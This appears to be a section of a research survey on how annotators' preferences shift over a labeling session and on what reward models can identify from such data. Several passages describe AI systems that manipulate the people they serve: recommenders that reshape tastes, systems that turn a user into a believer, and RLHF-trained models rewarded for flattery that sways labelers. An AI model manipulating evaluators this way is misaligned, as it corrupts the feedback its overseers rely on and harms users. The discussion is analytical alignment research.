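If c, the coefficient on accuracy times hours worked, is negative, the labeler gives accuracy less weight as the hours pass. The labeler's history has to multiply a feature that differs between the two responses, because a term that adds the same amount to both rewards cancels when they are compared. Analysts can also use the labeler's position in the session or the length of the previous pair in place of hours worked.

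This approach needs a log of what each labeler saw. Where the log is incomplete, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest substitutes, such as the share of sensitive prompts in a labeler's recent work. They also point out that the same workers may alternate between comparing responses and moderating disturbing content. In that case, even a complete log of the comparisons would omit part of the relevant history.

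Using a labeler's earlier choices to measure history is risky because those choices also reflect stable tastes. Suppose half the labelers always have an 80% chance of choosing the shorter response, the other half always have a 40% chance, and no choice affects the next. In the pooled data, labelers choose the shorter response 67% of the time after choosing a shorter one and 50% of the time after choosing a longer one. A model without separate terms for each labeler would fit this difference as an effect of the previous choice.

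When nobody has recorded the relevant history, an analyst can treat the labeler's state as hidden and infer it from their choices. A hidden Markov model gives the labeler a few possible states, a choice rule for each, and probabilities of moving between them. Suppose a labeler chooses the more accurate response 80% of the time when checking facts and 40% of the time when not, and each state lasts 50 comparisons on average. If the two states are equally likely at first and the labeler then picks the less accurate response three times in a row, the chance that they aren't checking is about 96%. If the states lasted only two or three comparisons, the labeler would often switch before the analyst could tell which state they were in.

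A continuous hidden state, such as the moving standard of length, can describe gradual change. But the analyst has to decide what the standard applies to and how it moves, then estimate its speed and starting point. A neural network could instead take a labeler's whole sequence of comparisons as input and learn its own summary of them. It would need sequences from many labelers, and its summary might have no clear meaning, which would make it hard to estimate what the same labeler would choose when rested.

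| Model of the state | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measured history, such as position or previous item | A log of what each labeler saw, in order | Misses any influence the analyst did not measure |
| Hidden state with a few values | Long sequences from each labeler, with states that last | Describes gradual change poorly |
| Continuous hidden state | Long sequences and a plausible rule for how the state moves | Results depend on the assumed rule |

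Fitting a complete reward network for every state the labeler might be in would take far too much data. A more realistic design uses one network for the shared reward and lets the labeler's state change only the weights of a few features, such as the response's length, its accuracy and the side of the screen it appears on.

### Evidence that analysts can estimate such states

Neuroscientists have fitted hidden Markov models to long series of choices by mice and people in perception experiments. The inferred states lasted for tens to hundreds of trials, and subjects often switched between them several times within a session. The mice had one engaged state, in which they relied heavily on the stimulus, and several biased states with frequent errors. This suggests that errors cluster in stretches when the animal is using another strategy, whereas researchers had commonly explained them as lapses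 that might occur on any trial.

Within each state, a logistic rule weights the stimulus and other influences, such as recent choices and rewards. In the basic model, the chance of switching states is fixed, so nothing the subject sees can cause a switch. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* extends the approach to study what drives the switches. A labeling model would need the same extension for f to depend on the pair shown.

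These experiments are good evidence that hidden states can be recovered from long sequences of choices, but they are much easier to analyze than labeling. The stimulus usually varies in one or two known ways and there is a correct answer, so an analyst can recognize the engaged state by its accuracy. Labelers compare long texts that differ in many ways, they rarely see a pair twice, and there may be no correct answer. An analyst could find two states in their choices, one favoring detail and one favoring brevity, and not know which was the attentive one.

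Psychologists have also tried to remove the influence of earlier items from ratings. In *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies* (2010), Mozer, Pashler and colleagues start from the finding that people can't use a rating scale absolutely and rely on reference points from recent experience. They treat the person's sensation of each item as hidden and infer it from the whole series of ratings, using a conditional random field, a statistical model for sequences. In two experiments where people estimated lengths the researchers already knew, the correction reduced the error in the ratings by over 20%.

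That is a substantial gain without any additional ratings. However, it depends on having true values, both to train the correction and to show that it helped, and nobody can directly measure the true quality of a response. A correction that made labelers' choices more regular might also remove something they had learned from the earlier items.

Similar effects occur outside the laboratory. In *Decision contamination in the wild*, Vinson, Dale and Jones (2019) analyzed more than 2.2 million Yelp business reviews and 4.2 million Amazon film and television reviews. Reviewers' ratings shifted away from their own previous ratings, and the influence faded over several reviews, roughly as a moving standard would produce. This is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment with a random order, because reviewers decide what to review and when. Both studies concern ratings of single items, not comparisons.

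### Existing reward models for language models

Few reward models for language models seem to include a rule for how the labeler's state changes, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Several come close. For example, the formula by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk includes a state but averages over it. They also predict that a labeler's preference for unconditionally validating responses rises with total exposure to distressing content, which amounts to a rule f that adds up exposure. Testing this prediction would require records that only the companies hold.

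*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a labeler with two modes, following the ideal choice probability or assigning labels at random. A hidden Markov model would add the probability of switching between modes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) examines how closely labelers meet the standard assumption of a fixed choice probability. Both papers are mainly about checking and motivating labelers.

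Sun and colleagues analyze an in-context reward model that averages a person's earlier comparisons, so the order of those comparisons has no effect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), "memory" means information that an AI system stores about its user, not the labeler's history.

### Systems that change the preferences they learn from

Research on recommendation has gone further, because platforms keep showing people new items while learning what they like. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a person's preferences by a vector p and each item by a vector q, both of length 1. The coordinates could stand for genres or themes. The person's liking for an item is the inner product p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After the person sees the item, their preferences become

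p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1,

where η sets the size of the step. People move toward items they like and away from items they dislike, which the researchers call biased assimilation. With η = 0.1, a person whose liking for an item starts at 0.5 reaches 0.83 after seeing it 10 times and 0.97 after 20.

This makes it almost trivial to maximize a person's liking. A system only has to find one item that the person likes slightly and show it over and over. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the system's total loss, compared with showing a perfect match every time, stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. The system has learned very little about the person and has changed their tastes to suit the item. If it shows each of many users the item closest to their tastes, those tastes converge on the few items available.

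Dean and Morgenstern therefore consider another goal, keeping people's preferences close to where they started. Always showing the nearest item fails because preferences drift toward it. A random mix of items works better if their pulls balance around the initial preferences. If people become less sensitive over time and the items are varied enough, the total loss under this goal grows only logarithmically with time. The system must be given the initial preferences or estimate them from reactions that its own recommendations have already influenced.

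Labeling projects also choose what labelers read. In the length-standard example, a random mix of short and long pairs keeps the standard near 200 words on average, but the standard rises if the project's newer models write longer answers. A developer might then conclude that labelers had always wanted longer answers.

The results are proofs about an assumed rule, with no data from people. Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that boredom would have the opposite effect, since repetition would make a person like something less. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) builds separate models of mere exposure, operant conditioning (learning from rewards) and hedonic adaptation (getting used to good or bad things). The three behaved differently in simulations, so a rule that fits one effect may work badly for another.

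### Decision processes with changing reward functions

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what an AI system should aim for when its actions change the person it serves. They extend the Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning, in which a system repeatedly acts, receives a reward and observes the world's new state. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process adds a set of cognitive states θ for the person. A cognitive state covers anything that affects the person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.

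Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can have different rewards in different cognitive states. The transition rule gives the probability of the next world state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action. This rule is a version of f with the system's action in place of the pair shown to the labeler.

A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob assigns a reward of −100 to being shown them. Seeing them turns him into a believer who assigns +100 instead, but he returns to his natural state if the system stops. In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show them, but as a believer he wants it to always show them.

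Maximizing the sum of the rewards Bob reports at each step means turning him into a believer whenever there are more than two steps, because the later gains outweigh the first loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change permanently from one reward function to another. If the changed person can give a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

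They compare eight objectives, which differ in whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Favors making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
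| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the system leaves their natural development unchanged | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Limits what the system can do and can still favor clickbait |
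| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that someone has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable cognitive state | May allow only inaction |

ParetoUD, one of the paper's own proposals, requires a policy to leave every reachable version of the person at least as well off as if the system did nothing. Among the policies that meet this requirement, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making another worse off. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets the requirement is to do nothing.

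Carroll and colleagues show that optimizing initial reward, which scores outcomes by the person's original preferences, can still change people, even though later changes in the person can't raise the score. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him writing poetry while he is miserable.

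Standard RLHF for language models can be compared to optimizing final reward, where an interaction is judged by the preferences a person has at its end, because labelers judge a response after reading it. If flattery or an authoritative tone changes a labeler's state during reading, the labeler judges the response in that changed state. The judgment then depends on the labeler's history even within a single comparison, and training rewards the model for causing changes that raise its ratings.

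Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their conclusion rests on very small examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that everyone knows the reward functions and how they change, and argue that this strengthens their point because the difficulty remains even with complete knowledge. They add that telling a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. A model of labelers has the same limitation, because its formulas don't distinguish a change caused by learning from one caused by tiredness.

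### Which judgments to represent

A model with states gives each response a different reward r(x, y, s) in each state, but the developer usually trains one policy. Someone therefore has to decide which state's reward, or what mixture of the states' rewards, to train the policy on.

Suppose response A is correct and response B reads better. For a new, rested labeler, correctness adds 1.0 to A's reward and better prose adds 0.4 to B's. Practice doubles the weight of correctness by the last week, and fatigue halves it by the end of each shift. The table shows the chance that the labeler chooses A.

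| | Start of shift | End of shift |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 65% | 52% |
| Last week | 83% | 65% |

The labeler favors A 65% of the time in both the first and the last judgments, and the average of the four cells is 66%. A practiced and rested labeler favors A 83% of the time. To recover that figure, the developer needs a model that separates the effect of practice from the effect of fatigue, so that the developer can keep the first and remove the second.

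There is a good argument for treating practice and fatigue differently. The new labeler, if shown the hidden error, would probably accept the practiced labeler's choice. The rested labeler, if shown a choice they had made while tired, would probably want to correct it. In both cases the labeler's earlier and later selves would agree, once informed, on which judgment to keep. The argument works less well for an acquired taste. A labeler who has grown tired of bulleted lists may see nothing wrong with either their old preference or their new one.

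The labeling work has hardly affected a labeler's first judgments. A user who asks one question hasn't read hundreds of similar responses that day, so a fresh labeler may be a better stand-in for that user. But new labelers sometimes misread guidelines and miss errors, which is why buyers expect to discard more of the early batches. Each labeler also supplies few first judgments. Like initial reward, these judgments leave out anything people learn later.

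Repeating a comparison shows how much a labeler's answer can vary between occasions, but not which answer to trust. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared two AI responses and said which they would rather receive. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If ties weren't allowed, a labeler with a fixed 80% chance of choosing one response would agree with themselves equally often. Participants could also answer "about the same", which can lower agreement without any reversal. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on comparisons where participants had called one response much better.

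The latest judgments reflect the most experience and the newest guidelines, and they are the natural choice when public opinion has moved. Son and colleagues place their method close to privileged reward, because it treats present preferences as the most important, and also close to initial reward, because future users will get a model fitted to their past preferences. Favoring the latest judgments carries the same risk that Carroll and colleagues see in final reward. If labelers have learned to accept a model's faults from months of reading its outputs, their latest judgments approve of those faults, and their initial objections no longer count.

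Averaging over all of a labeler's states uses every label and doesn't require the developer to rank the labeler's moods. It also makes sense when users vary in the same way. People ask chatbots questions late at night as well as in the morning, and a tired user may have good reason to want a shorter answer. But the average should then weight each state by how often users are in it, and a plain average instead uses how often labelers are. A tired user who would overlook a wrong dose of medicine also still needs the right one, so an average is a poor guide to qualities that matter whether or not anyone notices them.

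A reward model with a fatigue state can estimate the judgments labelers would make when rested, which removes the most obvious source of carelessness. It can also learn from labels made late in a shift, which is more efficient than discarding them, but only works if the model describes fatigue correctly. If labelers also handle harder prompts at the end of a shift, the model may remove a real difference between prompts along with the effect of fatigue.

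Reflective judgments are those a labeler would make after checking the facts, considering the arguments and thinking again. Of all the options, they come closest to what people would stand by, and some proposals that Carroll and colleagues class as privileged reward have the same aim. Reflective judgments are also the hardest to observe. People may never reach that state of reflection in practice, so a model would have to extrapolate to it. The arguments a person hears first may also determine what they conclude. Asking for written reasons doesn't guarantee reflection, since Wu's participants readily explained choices they had not made.

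A developer could avoid part of the choice by borrowing the idea behind ParetoUD and training only on comparisons where all the estimated states favor the same response. In the table, A wins in all four cells, so the developer would keep the comparison. If tired labelers gave correctness no weight, they would choose A only 40% of the time and the developer would drop the comparison, even though a practiced and rested labeler would still choose A 83% of the time. The rule would then discard the pairs in which an error is easy to miss.

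## What can be identified when preferences depend on the path

To train on rested judgments, informed ones or an average, a developer first needs to know what labelers would choose in each state. With fixed preferences, unlimited comparisons determine the reward differences for each prompt. They can determine much less when preferences depend on what labelers have already seen and chosen. How much they determine then depends on how the developer ordered the comparisons and on what the developer can assume about carryover, the effect of one comparison on the answer to a later one.

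### One order for everyone

Suppose every labeler judges the same two comparisons in the same order, and 70% choose response A over response B in the second one. The log-odds of choosing A are then

d + c = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85,

where d is A's reward minus B's for a labeler who has seen nothing else, and c is the carryover from the comparison before. The data determine the sum but not its parts.

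| Reward difference d | Carryover c | Chance of choosing A second | Chance of choosing A with nothing before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 50% |
| −1.10 | 1.95 | 70% | 25% |

Data from a million labelers would confirm the 70% but couldn't show which row is correct, even though A is the better response in one row and the worse one in another. Longer sequences don't help if everyone sees the same one, because each comparison always follows the same earlier comparisons and adds its own unknown carryover.

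Showing the comparisons in a second order does help. Suppose the developer picks half the labelers at random to judge A against B first, and 60% of them choose A. Nothing came before this choice, so d is 0.41, and the remaining 0.44 is carryover. The assignment has to be random because if morning workers got one order and evening workers the other, the time of day could explain the difference.

### Random orders and the number of histories

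If a computer draws a random order for each labeler, the labelers who get a particular history are a random sample of all labelers. The share of them who choose A therefore estimates the share of all labelers who would choose A after that history. This requires no assumptions about how carryover works or how labelers differ, but there must be enough labelers with each history.

Ten comparisons have 3,628,800 possible orders. A developer who wanted 100 labelers for each order would need about 363 million sessions. The table counts the possible histories before any one of the ten comparisons, including no history.

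| What may affect the choice | Possible histories |
|---|---|
| All earlier comparisons and their order | 986,410 |
| All earlier comparisons, but not their order | 512 |
| The last two comparisons and their order | 82 |
| Only the last comparison | 10 |
| Only the number of earlier comparisons | 10 |

These counts cover only what labelers saw. If their earlier choices also matter, the number in the top row rises to more than 300 million. A developer therefore has to make some assumption about carryover, and three kinds make the problem manageable.

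One is limited memory, as in the rows for the last one or two comparisons. Another is a small state, such as the number of comparisons so far or a standard of length, that summarizes everything relevant about the past. The developer can also assume that carryovers add up, so that the log-odds in comparison i are

dᵢ + the sum of cᵢⱼ over every earlier comparison j.

For ten comparisons, this formula has 10 reward differences and 90 carryovers, and the developer can identify all of them by randomizing the order of the comparisons. The formula also predicts choices after histories that no labeler has had. But a plain sum of carryovers rules out path dependence. The developer can allow for it by letting each carryover shrink as the number of comparisons between the earlier one and the current one increases.

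Randomizing the order also lets researchers test these assumptions. If labelers choose differently after X then Y than after Z then Y, their choices depend on more than the previous comparison. If the joint effect of X and Y differs from the sum of their separate effects, carryovers are not additive. These tests can miss small effects, and a long session may contain many of them.

A long record from one labeler can replace many short ones only if the relevant states recur. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, which is about inferring rewards from actions, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that if every state occurs infinitely often, the observed frequency of each action in a state converges to its true probability. A labeler can be tired or attentive many times, so a developer who can tell which state the labeler is in can estimate the choice probabilities for each state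 from one long record. This doesn't work if the state is the labeler's complete history, which never recurs because it grows with every comparison.

### The labeler's own choices

A developer can randomize what labelers see but not what they choose, so stable differences in taste can still look like an effect of earlier choices.

Suppose half the labelers always have a 90% chance of choosing A and the other half always have a 10% chance, so no choice affects the next. Among those who choose A first, nine in ten belong to the group that favors A, so the chance that one of them chooses A again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Among those who choose B first, only 18% choose A the second time. A model that attributed this gap to carryover from the first choice would estimate an effect of 3.03 in log-odds.

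The economist James Heckman gave this problem its standard terms in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981). Under true state dependence, an experience makes a person later behave differently from an otherwise identical person who didn't have it. Under spurious state dependence, the experience only reveals something that was already true of the person. Heckman's example was that people who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again. Chen and Risen's objection to the free-choice paradigm applies the same reasoning to ratings.

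Heckman explains the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. Each person draws from their own urn, and a red ball means the event happens.

| What happens to the urns | Counterpart in labeling | Do past choices predict later ones? | Do they change later ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same mix and returns each ball | Identical, fixed preferences | No | No |
| People have different mixes and return each ball | Stable differences in taste | Yes | No |
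| Everyone starts with the same mix, and drawing red adds red balls | Choosing changes preferences | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone starts with the same mix, and random balls are replaced after each draw, whatever its color | Moods that come and go | Yes, but less as time passes | No |

Separating these cases requires several choices from each person, and in the labeling example two are not enough. Suppose all labelers are identical and start with a 50% chance of choosing A, which rises to 82% after they choose A and falls to 18% after they choose B. Their first two choices would look exactly like those of the two groups with stable tastes. But after A and then B, the third choice would be A half the time if tastes are stable and 18% of the time if it depends on the last choice.

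Heckman applied a model that allows for both explanations to the employment of married women. Having worked before made women past their childbearing years more likely to work later, even after allowing for unmeasured differences between them, but methods that handled those differences badly greatly overstated the effect. The unmeasured differences also faded over the years, as in the urn with random replacement. Although this evidence is about employment rather than labeling, it suggests that giving each labeler a fixed taste may not be enough to remove a spurious effect.

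In some cases, even unlimited records of choices can't distinguish preferences that shift during labeling from fixed preferences that differ between labelers. The classic Pólya urn is an example. The urn starts with one ball for A and one for B, and the labeler makes each choice by drawing a ball, then returns it with another of the same kind. Each choice makes the same choice more likely next time. Yet every sequence of choices is exactly as probable as it would be if each labeler had a fixed probability of choosing A, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. For example, the sequence A-A-B-B has a probability of 1/30 under both explanations.

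Heckman's own version of the urn can be distinguished from fixed tastes because only red draws add balls. If everyone starts with one red ball and one black ball, and each red draw adds one red ball, the probability of drawing red then black is 1/6, and the probability of drawing black then red is 1/4. With fixed tastes, these would be equal. Labelers' preferences may not change in a way that produces such a difference.

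An experiment could distinguish fixed tastes from even a Pólya urn. The developer could randomly give some labelers a first pair in which almost everyone chooses the short response, and others a first pair in which almost everyone chooses the long one. If tastes are fixed, the two groups should make the same choices on average afterward, while under the urn their choices should differ. However, the groups have also read different responses, so a difference could come from the reading instead of the choosing.

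### Four choices per labeler

The dynamic logit is a model that separates stable tastes from the effect of the last choice without an experiment. The log-odds that a labeler chooses A are

α + γ · (1 if the labeler's previous choice was A, otherwise 0).

Here α is the labeler's own leaning toward A, and γ is the effect of the previous choice. The effect γ is the same for every labeler, but α can have any distribution. The econometrician Gary Chamberlain showed that four choices per person are enough to determine γ if nothing else varies from one choice to the next.

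The sequences A-A-B-B and A-B-A-B both start with A, end with B and contain two A's. In each, two of the last three choices follow an A and one follows a B. Everything that depends on α therefore cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. The only remaining difference is that the second A follows an A in the first sequence and a B in the second, so the ratio is exp(γ).

| | Two groups with stable tastes | Identical labelers affected by their last choice |
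|---|---|---|
| Share with A-A-B-B | 0.81% | 6.05% |
| Share with A-B-A-B | 0.81% | 0.29% |
| Estimated γ | 0 | 3.03 |

The method gives the right answer in both cases, even though the first two choices look the same in both. It also wastes data, because only these two sequences and their mirror images carry information about γ. In the example with stable tastes, about 3% of labelers produce one of these four sequences.

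Real comparisons differ from one another, so a developer could fit them into the model by coding each choice as "shorter" or "longer". Each labeler's α then represents their taste for brevity, and other features, such as which response is more accurate, have weights β that all labelers share.

Honoré and Kyriazidou (2000), in *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models with Lagged Dependent Variables*, show that four choices per person can still determine γ and β in such a model. The argument uses only people whose third and fourth comparisons have the same features, because α doesn't cancel for anyone else. The features must also vary enough between the second and third comparisons. Chamberlain had shown that three choices don't determine the model.

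Exact matches are rare when features vary continuously, so Honoré and Kyriazidou give more weight to people whose third and fourth comparisons are more alike. With this weighting, the estimates improve more slowly than usual as data is added, and even more slowly when there are many features. They point out that exact matches are more practical in experiments, where the researcher controls the features. This applies to labeling projects, because the developer chooses the pairs.

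Honoré and Weidner (2020), in *Moment Conditions for Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects*, remove the need for matches by deriving equations in γ and β that hold for every value of α and for any features. If the equations have a unique solution, quadrupling the number of labelers halves the error, as in ordinary estimation. They show that the equations again require at least four choices. They also derive equations for models in which more than one earlier choice matters, but these equations need longer sequences.

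These results depend on several assumptions that labeling may violate:

- Apart from the effect of the last choice, a labeler's choices are independent over time. A mood that lasts for several comparisons would make choices repeat, and the model would count this as part of γ.
- Only the last choice matters. In the Pólya urn, every earlier choice matters, but A-A-B-B and A-B-A-B are equally common, so the method would report a γ of zero.
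- The noise is logistic. Without this assumption, Honoré and Kyriazidou can determine γ and β only up to a common scale. A developer would learn the direction of the carryover and its size relative to the feature weights, but not how much it changes the log-odds.
- There is no time trend, at least in Honoré and Kyriazidou's version. A steady trend makes the third and fourth comparisons different by definition, so the method can't allow for growing fatigue.

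*Revisiting Panel Data Discrete Choice Models with Lagged Dependent Variables* (Dobronyi, Ouyang and Yang, 2023) addresses the last two problems with a method that permits time trends and needs no particular distribution for the noise. The method uses "identification at infinity", which relies on extreme values of some feature. In labeling, these might be pairs in which one response is so much better that nearly everyone chooses it. Such pairs provide little information about close calls, so a project may not have many of them.

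Earlier choices may also affect which comparison comes next. In some projects, a conversation continues from the response the labeler chose. Bonhomme, Dano and Graham's *Identification in a Binary Choice Panel Data Model with a Predetermined Covariate* studies a binary feature that can respond to earlier choices in any way. It gives a condition under which the feature's effect cannot be determined uniquely, however many choices each person makes. Most models, including the logit, meet this condition.

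The result assumes that nobody knows how the feature responds, but a developer who picks the next pair by a written rule does know. If the rule includes some randomness, so that every pair has a known chance of appearing, the developer can give more weight to labelers who saw unlikely pairs. The weighted data then resemble data in which the pairs didn't depend on earlier choices.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the dynamic logit identifies the carryover and the shared weights, but four choices are too few to estimate any one labeler's α precisely. These estimates are not enough for a reward model that has to predict how much labelers value brevity.

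### What changing tastes can explain

The dynamic logit gives each labeler a fixed taste. *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) allows tastes to change in any way over time, as long as a person's choices don't affect how their tastes change. People always choose what they currently like best. An analyst who can't see their tastes will still find that past choices predict later ones, much as a person's vote in one election predicts that person's vote in the next.

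Frick and colleagues prove that the model can't fit every pattern of choices. They give four conditions that hold exactly when changing tastes of this kind can explain the choices. One concerns options that people saw but didn't choose.

Their example uses two stores with similar customers. Both sell a regular brand of milk and an organic one, and in one week the second store also offers another organic brand. At both stores, 80% of customers buy the regular brand, so the extra brand has drawn buyers only from the other organic one. The customers who bought the regular brand therefore have the same mix of tastes at both stores. If both stores sell the same two brands the next week, the condition requires these customers to make the same choices on average. Frick and colleagues note that this rules out the mere-exposure effect, in which merely seeing the extra brand changes what customers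 buy.

Ordinary comparisons can't usefully test this condition, because every labeler gets only two responses. The developer would have to offer some labelers a third response. But ordinary comparisons can test another consequence of the model. If tastes change independently of what people see and do, then a randomly assigned first pair can't affect the overall share of labelers who choose A from the second pair.

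In the earlier example of a moving standard of length, labelers chose the brief response A 62% of the time after judging a pair of short responses and 38% of the time after judging a pair of long ones. If the developer assigned the first pair at random, tastes that change independently of the labeling could not explain this gap, even if labelers differ in unknown ways and their moods persist. The developer could conclude that judging the first pair changed later choices, but not whether the change came from reading the responses or from choosing between them.

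Frick and colleagues also deal with cases where people choose their own histories. Parents who choose one elementary school may have different after-school options from parents who choose another, so nobody observes what the first school's parents would choose from the second school's options. If the first school admits applicants by lottery, the choices of those who lose and attend the second school show this, because they wanted the same school as the winners and only chance determined who got in.

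A labeling project could use the same idea when conversations continue from the chosen response. When labelers prefer response A to response B, the developer could occasionally continue from B instead. Those labelers' later choices would show what people who preferred A would choose in a conversation that follows B. This requires that the switch itself doesn't affect their choices, which is doubtful if they notice it.

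The main theorem assumes that the analyst knows the choice frequencies after every relevant history, so an analyst with real data again faces the problem of counting histories. The theorem also assumes that there is no true state dependence. An earlier working paper by the same researchers extends the model to tastes that depend on past consumption, provided the analyst also records what each person received.

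### The first comparison in a session

The developer can estimate labelers' preferences at a first encounter without assuming anything about how carryover works within a session. Suppose the developer picks each labeler's first comparison at random. No earlier comparison in the session can have affected the answer, so the share of labelers who choose A over B when that comparison comes first estimates the average chance that labelers choose A at a first encounter, however strongly that choice affects later ones.

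Using only the first label from each session leaves one usable label per session. A labeler who judges 100 pairs a day for a six-week contract of 30 working days produces 3,000 labels, of which 30 come first in a session. To estimate a preference probability near 50% for one pair to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 385 first labels for that pair. A shared reward network reduces the number needed for each pair, but only by assuming that different pairs have something in common.

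The guarantee also depends on what counts as a fresh start. If one session still affects the first choice in the next, only each labeler's very first label is free of carryover, and that label comes from someone new to the task. Instructions and practice examples are also part of the history, so if everyone reads the same ones, the results apply to labelers who have read them.

Like any pooled labels, labelers' first choices determine the average probability of choosing one option over another, but not the average difference in reward between the two. There may be no single set of rewards that matches these probabilities.

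### Long-run averages

Another guarantee uses every label but requires the influence of the past to fade, so that choices far apart in a labeler's sequence are nearly independent. If the developer also keeps the same mix of comparisons and the same pattern in their order, the share of times the labeler chooses A settles at a value that doesn't depend on their initial preferences. This is the law of large numbers for weakly dependent observations.

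That value depends on the schedule as well as the labeler. Suppose response A is more accurate and response B is better written, and a labeler chooses A 80% of the time if the previous pair contained an obvious factual error and 40% of the time otherwise.

| Share of pairs with an obvious error | Long-run share choosing A | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | −0.24 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 |
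| 90% | 76% | 1.15 |

All three shares correctly describe the same labeler, and more data would make each more precise. Yet the reward model scores B higher under one schedule and A higher under the other two. A developer who has recorded which pairs contained errors can estimate the 80% and the 40% separately and calculate the share for any schedule, but the average alone isn't enough to do this.

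The longer a labeler's past affects their choices, the less information each label adds. If the correlation between two choices halves with every step between them, 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 333 independent ones. If the effect of the past lasts longer than the session, the labels still reflect the labeler's initial preferences.

In the Pólya urn, the influence of the first choices never fades. The fraction of the time each labeler chooses A still settles, but at a value that differs between labelers and is determined by chance early on. A labeler whose first few pairs set a lasting standard would behave similarly, so the developer would have to average over many labelers, each starting with randomly chosen pairs.

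Projects that keep adding new model versions don't meet the other condition, because each new version changes the schedule. By the time choices have settled, labelers may be reading different kinds of responses.

### What comparisons cannot determine

Even if a developer knew every choice probability after every history, the rewards would still contain one free constant for each history, just as a time-varying reward model has one for each period. With 3 responses and 10 histories, there are 30 rewards but only 20 independent differences, which leaves 10 constants undetermined.

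The developer can therefore learn that a labeler prefers A to B after one history and B to A after another, but not whether the labeler values A more after the first history than after the second. Comparisons alone don't provide the numbers needed for an objective that adds up rewards over a person's changing states, such as the real-time reward in the analysis by Carroll and colleagues.

If the consistency β also varies with history, each history has an unknown scale as well. Lang and colleagues cite a more general result that a person's values and their way of choosing cannot both be learned from behavior without further assumptions.

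Cao and colleagues prove a counterpart for people who plan ahead. In their model, each action brings an immediate reward and leads to another state. For a given set of observed choice probabilities, anyone can pick an arbitrary value v(s) for each state s, and exactly one reward function will be consistent with it:

reward of action a in state s = log p(a|s) + v(s) − δ · (average v of the next state).

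Here p(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in state s, δ is the discount factor on later rewards, and the noise scale is set to 1. If the person doesn't look ahead, δ is zero and the formula has one free constant per state, as with separate histories.

Planning can remove this freedom. A person who gives up something now to reach a better state reveals how much that state is worth to them. Cao and colleagues show that observing choices made under the same reward function, but with two different discount rates or in sufficiently different environments, can determine that function up to one overall constant. Frick and colleagues can compare utility across time when people choose today between sets of options for tomorrow. Labelers normally make no such choices, because they pick the better of two responses and their pick doesn't affect which pair they see next.

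Asking labelers to plan wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give an exact condition for identifying rewards from the combined choices of several people who share those rewards but act in different environments. They also prove that the condition always fails if part of the state, such as the time of day, changes independently of people's actions and the rest of the state. If rewards can depend on the time of day in any way, the choices of any number of people won't reveal whether responses are worth more in the morning than in the evening.

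If the developer assumes that a response's reward is a weighted sum of a few features, there may be no free constants left, but only because the assumption fixes what the comparisons leave undetermined. Ratings, unlike comparisons, record levels, but when scores rise during a session, as they did at Bing, either the rewards or the use of the scale may have changed.

Nor can the data determine which history should count, since that depends on what the reward model is for.

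In the table, "elementary" means a result follows in a few steps from the choice model or from standard probability theory. The other results are published theorems.

| Assumptions | What unlimited data determine | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the same order, with any carryover | Choice probabilities in that order, but not the rewards behind them | Elementary |
| Random first comparison and a fresh start each session | Average first choices | Elementary |
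| Random order, with any carryover | Average choices after each history that occurs often enough | Elementary |
| Random order, with limited memory, additive carryover or a small recorded state | Average choices after all histories, including unseen ones if the assumption covers them | Elementary |
| The past fades and the schedule stays the same | Long-run choice shares for that schedule | Elementary |
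| Fixed individual tastes, logistic noise, an effect of the last choice only, and four choices each | The effect of the last choice | Chamberlain |
| The same, with features that match in the third and fourth comparisons and vary enough before that | The effect of the last choice and the shared feature weights | Honoré and Kyriazidou |
| The same without matching features, if the equations have a unique solution | The same quantities, with faster gains from more data | Honoré and Weidner |
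| Fixed individual tastes and a feature that responds to earlier choices in an unknown way | In most models, no unique value for the feature's effect | Bonhomme and colleagues |
| Tastes that change independently of what people see and do | How rankings change over time, but not levels of reward | Frick and colleagues |
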